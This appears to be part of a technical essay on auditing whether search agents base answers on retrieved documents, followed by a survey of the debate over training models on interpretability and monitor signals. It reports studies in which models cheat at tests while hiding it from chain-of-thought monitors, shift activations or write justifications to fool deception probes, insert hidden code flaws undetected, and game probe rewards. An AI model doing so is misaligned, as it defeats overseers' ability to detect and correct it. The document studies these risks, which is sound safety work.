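A new probe can be accurate because it detects response length instead of dependence on documents, since answers that depend on documents may come from longer responses or more searches. Cheng and colleagues checked this by comparing responses with similar lengths and search counts. The AUROC of their 3B probe fell only from 0.959 to 0.934 on Natural Questions and from 0.871 to 0.842 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Probes trained on shuffled labels had close to chance accuracy, as expected.

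The labels also need checking because random sampling could change some answers even if the documents had no effect. In Search-G1, the model samples its original answer at random, but after the documents are deleted, it generates an answer by always choosing the most likely token. When Cheng and colleagues used the same procedure for both answers, between 93 and 96 percent of the labels stayed the same. A developer can measure this noise by having the model answer again with the documents still in place and counting how often the answer changes.

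A model fails the probe test if most of the answers that the old probe scores highly stay the same when the evidence is deleted, or if a fresh probe performs near chance. A model that failed the direct audit still fails even if the fresh probe is accurate. The probe's accuracy shows only that the activations distinguish answers that depend on evidence from those that don't, and the model may produce very few answers that depend on evidence.

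### Shuffling the signal

A reward can improve a model even if its scores are meaningless. It may add useful randomness, strengthen regularization or increase the size of the updates. Shrestha and colleagues found that random marks on images worked as well as correct human marks.

As a control, the developer can train another model with the audit scores shuffled among the correct responses to each question. This keeps the sizes of the rewards but removes their connection with individual responses. In the jacket example, two scores of 0.9 and two of 0.3 can be arranged in six ways, one of which is the original. The developer should therefore draw a new arrangement for every group, so that the connection disappears on average.

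Shuffling scores among responses to the same question tests whether the signal distinguishes better responses from worse ones, while shuffling them between questions tests whether it distinguishes the questions on which evidence matters. GRPO learns from comparisons within a question, so the first test matters more for a score like d in Search-G1. In Cheng and colleagues' control, GRPO's advantages correlated with human judgments of support when computed from the real scores (0.41) but not from shuffled ones (0.02), which is evidence that the scores carried real information.

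If the model trained on shuffled scores does as well on the separate audit as the one trained on real scores, the audit signal has failed, even if both do better than the original model. The developer could get the same benefit from random rewards with less work.

### Comparing models after equal training

All the models in these comparisons should start from the same weights and train on the same questions, with the same number of updates and responses. Otherwise, extra training could explain the gain. Wang's medical-image audit included such a comparison.

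Cheng and colleagues gave every method the same limit on responses and updates, but some methods used more computation because they also called a judge, ran extra models or generated more text for their rewards. If the audit doubles the computation needed for training, the developer should also test the ordinary reward with twice the computation.

Each method also needs several training runs, because results vary with the random seed. With four runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for an average extends about 1.59 standard deviations in each direction, or 3.2 points if accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs. Testing each model on more questions does not solve this problem, as Cheng and colleagues point out, because there are still only four independent runs.

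A gain that disappears at equal exposure counts as a failure. If the confidence interval for the difference includes both zero and a useful gain, the result is inconclusive, and the developer needs more runs before making any claim.

### Asking people to check the support and the reasoning

Human readers can catch problems that automated audits share. In Cheng and colleagues' human check of Search-G1, three annotators chose each label by majority vote, and a fourth decided when all three disagreed. Agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

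The annotators also read answers from a version of Search-G1 trained without the bonus for relying on documents. They found full support for 45.0 percent of its answers, compared with 73.3 percent for the full version and 40.0 percent for an untrained model with a search tool. With 180 answers from each agent, the margin of error for a difference is about 10 percentage points, so the bonus clearly made a difference. But the bonus also increased the number of searches on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so part of the improvement could come from having more documents to support the answer.

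Annotators should check the model's reasoning as well as the support for its answer. The shop's page fully supports $80, even when the model calculated 100 − 20. An annotator who has the page can approve the answer without reading the calculation, just as the ideal judge in the theorem can ignore the reasoning. The developer should therefore ask separately whether each step follows and whether the steps lead to the answer. Annotators should not know which model wrote a response.

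The trained model fails this check if its answers are no better supported than those of the model trained only for correctness. It also fails if support improves while the share of responses with sound reasoning falls. That pattern would suggest the model finds the right documents but has become worse at using them.

### Counting every question

Many audits examine only correct answers, or only correct answers that followed a search. This makes sense when measuring dependence, but it can make a worse model look better. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions:

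| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 50 |
| Correct answers with full support | 60 | 45 |
| Support among correct answers | 75% | 90% |
| Support among all questions | 60% | 45% |

Model B looks more reliable if the developer counts only correct answers, but it gives users fewer supported answers. It may have learned to answer only easy questions, or to refuse when reasoning from the evidence takes several steps.

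The developer should choose the questions in advance and count wrong answers, refusals and badly formatted responses as failures. Answers from memory should go in a separate category, because no document supports them. When Cheng and colleagues scored every agent on the same 600 questions, Search-G1's advantage over the agent trained with a GPT-5 judge almost disappeared.

A separate score for questions that the original model could not answer without documents is also useful, because the trained model is less likely to answer them from recall. On such questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, Search-G1 answered 32.7 percent correctly at 3B and 35.6 percent at 7B, compared with 25.4 and 27.8 percent for Search-R1. These figures exclude responses in the wrong format, so they still do not cover every question.

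The developer should look for a rise in supported correct answers as a share of the whole list. If that share stays level or falls while support among correct answers rises, the model has become more selective without becoming more useful, and the training should count as a failure.

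## Whether developers should train on audit signals

Once a developer trains a model on an audit signal, that audit becomes a poor test of the model. Some AI safety researchers conclude that developers should never train on such signals. They are mostly concerned with models that deceive or cheat. Missing that behavior could do far more harm than missing an unsupported citation, but their argument applies to any audit.

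### The argument against

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train a model only on its output, and not on what interpretability techniques show about how it produced that output. Developers use these techniques to detect misbehavior. If they train on what a technique finds, he argues, the model will learn to hide its misbehavior from that technique, and they will lose their means of detecting it.

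The argument depends on five claims, and some could be true while others are false:

1. The developer needs the audit to find faults that the output does not show.
2. A model can improve its score by hiding a fault as well as by fixing it, and training reinforces either one.
3. A small amount of training pressure is enough to produce hiding.
4. Once the audit stops working, the developer has no other test that would reveal the fault.
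5. Indirect use has the same effect. For example, a developer who repairs the training tasks on which a monitor caught the model cheating may be selecting for cheating that the monitor misses.

The 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, which prompted Mowshowitz's article, supports the second claim but complicates the third. Early in training, adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than one trained without the monitor. With further training, the agent learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Mowshowitz suggests that the agent learned to avoid the cheat first because that is easier to learn than fooling the monitor. The monitor's score would look good in both phases, so a developer could not use it to decide when to stop training.

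The monitor in that study read the agent's reasoning but not its actions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay that reviews other groups' experiments, cites Josh Levy's point that this made cheating easy to hide, since the agent could keep cheating in its code as long as it cleaned up its reasoning. OpenAI's recommendation was also narrower than Mowshowitz's rule. OpenAI advised against strong optimization pressure on chains of thought, and it had found no evidence yet for the fifth claim, though it considered the effect possible.

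Training only on outputs doesn't guarantee that an audit will keep working either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways such training can make bad behavior harder to detect in the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And if safe-looking reasoning makes a safe output more likely, rewarding the output also reinforces that reasoning.

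### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research into these methods without claiming that frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, should adopt them. Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. He includes four kinds of training:

- adding a probe's score to the loss and passing gradients through the probe
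- adding the score to a reward, with no gradient through the probe
- changing the activations during training, for example with a steering vector
- any of these, with regular refitting of the probe or other tool

Nanda points out that all training relies on an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. For example, rewarding outputs that look good to a judge can teach a model to produce bad outputs that look good. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on behavior but forbid training on internals. Internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as doing something for the right reasons. Basing answers on evidence is one such goal, since the answer "Berlin" looks the same whether the model read it or recalled it.

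He also argues that training tends to raise the reward in the easiest way available. If the only way is to fool the audit, the audit has to withstand a lot of optimization pressure. If good behavior also raises the reward, fooling the audit only has to be harder than behaving well. For a search agent, this is a reason to train on questions that the documents can answer. If the documents don't contain the answer, rewarding the agent for depending on them teaches it little except how to fool the audit.

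Nanda also questions the first claim. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and he describes Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental. If an audit barely works, developers would lose less by training on it than the argument implies.

### The objection about frontier developers

One commenter on Nanda's post replied that he had mischaracterized the critics. According to the commenter, they objected that Goodfire, the company behind RLFR, might sell frontier developers help with training on internals. They wanted to keep interpretability as a held-out test for those developers' models, regardless of what researchers did with small ones.

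Nanda doubted that this was Goodfire's plan. He thought frontier developers would adopt the technique only for a large benefit, because changing their training systems would be difficult. When a commenter asked why a developer couldn't just add a probe's score to the reward, Nanda conceded that this would be only "fairly annoying". Another commenter estimated that the change would take a few days at most. Technical difficulty is therefore weak protection, and if the research succeeds, frontier developers could adopt the technique sooner than Nanda first suggested.

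Bronson Schoen made a different objection in the comments. A developer who trains on outputs can still use the reasoning and the activations as tests. If the developer trains on activations and the bad behavior disappears, the activations may have become misleading, and no deeper signal is left to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, so a linear probe might fail while a nonlinear probe, or a probe for a different concept, still works.

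### Byrnes's conditions

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes (2026) agrees with Mowshowitz about ordinary language models. He allows an exception if interpretability becomes so good that it detects every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely. He mainly defends such training for a different kind of learning system, modeled on the human brain.

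His example is compassion. A person can feel distress on believing that a distant friend is suffering, so Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to the content of beliefs. In his account, this does not directly corrupt the beliefs, because three conditions hold:

- The brain stores beliefs and desires separately.
- Beliefs change in response to errors in predicting the world.
- Rewards change desires, which determine how good or bad a plan seems, and do not directly change beliefs.

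A language model does not separate beliefs from desires in this way. One commenter suggested gradient routing, a technique that limits which weights a training signal can change, but noted that a model may not have separate weights for beliefs and desires.

Byrnes later added that the design can still fail if the system happens to produce a deceptive plan that the audit does not detect, because the reward will make the system more likely to repeat that plan. Reading a frozen copy of a language model has a similar weakness. For example, an agent might mention a document's number by chance, receive a higher score for evidence use, and start mentioning document numbers more often.

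### Guiding training without fighting the gradient

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that simply training against a probe teaches a model to fool the probe. The essay proposes controlling what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang gets better at mathematics and also starts talking like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the update into labeled parts, some for mathematics and some for the slang, and the developer can choose which to keep.

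Deleting the pirate parts from each update does not work. Training on the text still rewards the slang, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire calls this "fighting" the gradient and claims that other algorithms avoid the problem. The essay names several related methods but does not explain how to select what the model learns in the pirate example.

A developer can follow the same principle when training for evidence use by choosing questions that are easiest to answer correctly by reading the document. Documents about invented people or recent changes would work. An audit reward would then favor the same behavior as the outcome reward.

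Goodfire also cites RLFR, in which the probes still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues call this "only a first data point". Goodfire acknowledges that the proposed ways to keep interpretability useful as a test are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

### Rewarding evidence use or penalizing misconduct

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, a Google DeepMind study by Kaufmann and colleagues, offers a way to predict when training on the chain of thought will hide information. It divides the reward into one part for the output and another for the reasoning. The parts are aligned if they favor compatible behavior, in conflict if satisfying one makes the other harder to satisfy, and orthogonal if neither affects the other. In the experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

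The same classification can be applied to evidence use:

| Situation | Outcome reward favors | Added reward favors | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating raises the test score, and a monitor penalizes reasoning that mentions it | Cheating | Reasoning that does not mention cheating | In conflict |
| Only the document contains the answer | Reading | Reading | Aligned |
| The model also remembers the answer | Reading or recall | Reading | Orthogonal |
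| The document is wrong and the model remembers the right answer | Recall | Reading | In conflict |

Rewarding evidence use should therefore cause less hiding than penalizing cheating, as long as the documents are usually correct and necessary. But rewarding a desirable property can still go wrong. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used a correctness probe as the only reward, their model learned to imitate the style of correct solutions.

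Losing the audit also matters less for evidence use than for hidden intentions, which weakens the fourth claim. A developer can change a fact in a document and see whether the answer changes correctly, without examining the activations. There is no comparably simple test for whether a model is hiding its intentions.

The training could still do wider damage by making the model's activations harder to read in general. Nanda speculates that training on internals to improve abilities would harm audits less than training on internals to make a model safe.

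### Frozen copies and live activations

In this debate, "frozen" can describe either the model or the probe. Goodfire freezes the copy of the model that the probe reads, while Nanda discusses freezing the probe as the model it reads continues to change. The activations may then drift away from what the probe learned to detect, but he expects a developer could probably train a new probe afterward.

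Nanda worries more about repeatedly refitting the probe during training. Each new probe removes the latest way of avoiding detection, so the model could eventually develop activations that no probe of that type can read. One commenter replied that the activations might keep changing in ways that a new probe can still read, and that Nanda had given no clear reason to expect otherwise.

Search-G1 falls between these arrangements because it regularly replaces both its frozen copy and its probes. The refitted probes still worked fairly well at checkpoint 150, so evidence use was still readable then despite the refitting, though longer training could change that.

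*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a FAR.AI study reviewed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, tested deception probes on models that could cheat at programming by copying the expected test results into their code. When the probe's score was part of the reward, some models' activations shifted so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. Others wrote justifications for the cheating that lowered the probe's score. A large enough penalty from the probe, combined with a strong KL penalty, produced honest models.

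In the study, activations also shifted when models were trained without a probe in the reward. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, but a new probe trained on the programming task still separated cheating from non-cheating perfectly. Keeping a probe out of training therefore does not guarantee it will stay accurate. These results also support Nanda's expectation that a new probe can work after an old one fails.

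### Keeping other audits back

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes an argument by Matt MacDermott for testing finished models with a detector instead of training on it. Suppose 90 of every 100 models a developer could train are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals the developer did not intend. If 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones pass the test, nine of the 10 aligned models and nine of the 90 misaligned ones will pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned.

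Now suppose the developer trains on the test, and models can easily learn to pass it without changing their goals. All 100 models may then pass, though still only 10 are aligned.

Discarding the models that fail the test also leaves it unable to distinguish among the rest, because they have all passed it. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the aligned share of passing models from 50 to 90 percent if its errors were independent of the first test's, but would leave it at 50 percent if its errors were the same. A held-out audit should therefore work differently from the training audit.

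Goodfire proposes using fast interpretability tools during training and slower, more flexible ones for testing. It warns that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent the tests can be.

Another option is to train on several audits at once. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code without alerting monitors. The model used its reasoning to evade the monitor when only the code or only the reasoning was monitored. With both monitored, it could not use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor.

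The essay cites this as evidence that training on a diverse set of audits may be safe, and even considers training on all of them. Commenters replied that without a held-out test, a developer could not tell whether a model was behaving well or had become better at hiding bad behavior. Anthropic's experiment does not answer this objection, because the researchers had asked for the flaws and knew what to look for.

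### What developers say they do

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra nevertheless reports reduced monitorability, meaning that the model's reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehavior. Training on outputs could contribute through the two mechanisms described earlier, but other changes to the model or its training could also be responsible.

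The rule about graders does not cover all training. In the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method for teaching safety rules, the model learns from written reasoning as well as answers. Schoen objects that OpenAI has not shown that models trained this way remain monitorable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that this training is probably safe, partly because the reasoning and answers are meant to follow the same rules.

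According to the same essay, Anthropic's Sam Bowman has also said that the judge used in training does not see the chain of thought. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic exposed the reasoning to training by mistake. It adds that Anthropic does not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring in its risk report, so preventing these mistakes was not a top priority.

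OpenAI has made a similar mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI used the affected grader on 1.5 percent of training responses for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review describes a scenario in which the grader penalizes the few responses that mention misaligned goals. If these are 0.1 percent of the responses it grades, they are 15 in a million of all training responses (the review's printed figure is ten times too high).

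The model could then learn to stop mentioning those goals without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its average monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer acknowledges that the staff may have read enough responses to rule it out.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations and, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". The Forum is an industry body for frontier developers. Its recommendations and the companies' statements are about chains of thought, so they do not settle whether a developer may reward a model for using retrieved documents.

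### Safeguards and the remaining disagreement

Mowshowitz's rule would forbid any training on an audit of the model's internal method. Critics whose main concern is losing the held-out test could accept some uses under these safeguards:

- Before training, the developer reserves audits that work differently from the one in the reward, and does not use them to choose settings or checkpoints.
- The reward covers evidence use only. Deception probes and chain-of-thought monitors stay out of training.
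- Any reward probe reads a frozen copy, and no gradient passes through it.
- The developer discards a model that fails a held-out audit and reports how many attempts it made. If a bad model has a 10 percent chance of passing, ten independent attempts give a 65 percent chance that at least one bad model passes.
- Software prevents graders from seeing the chain of thought, and the developer discloses any failures.

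The two sides still disagree about who has to supply the evidence. Schoen expects frontier developers to adopt any useful technique unless someone has shown that it hides information from audits. He thinks this is backwards and wants them to have a reliable held-out detector first. Nanda thinks other researchers could easily test for hiding, and he opposes ruling out a promising area on untested assumptions. Even if a technique does hide information from an audit, he would want to know whether the audit was useful.
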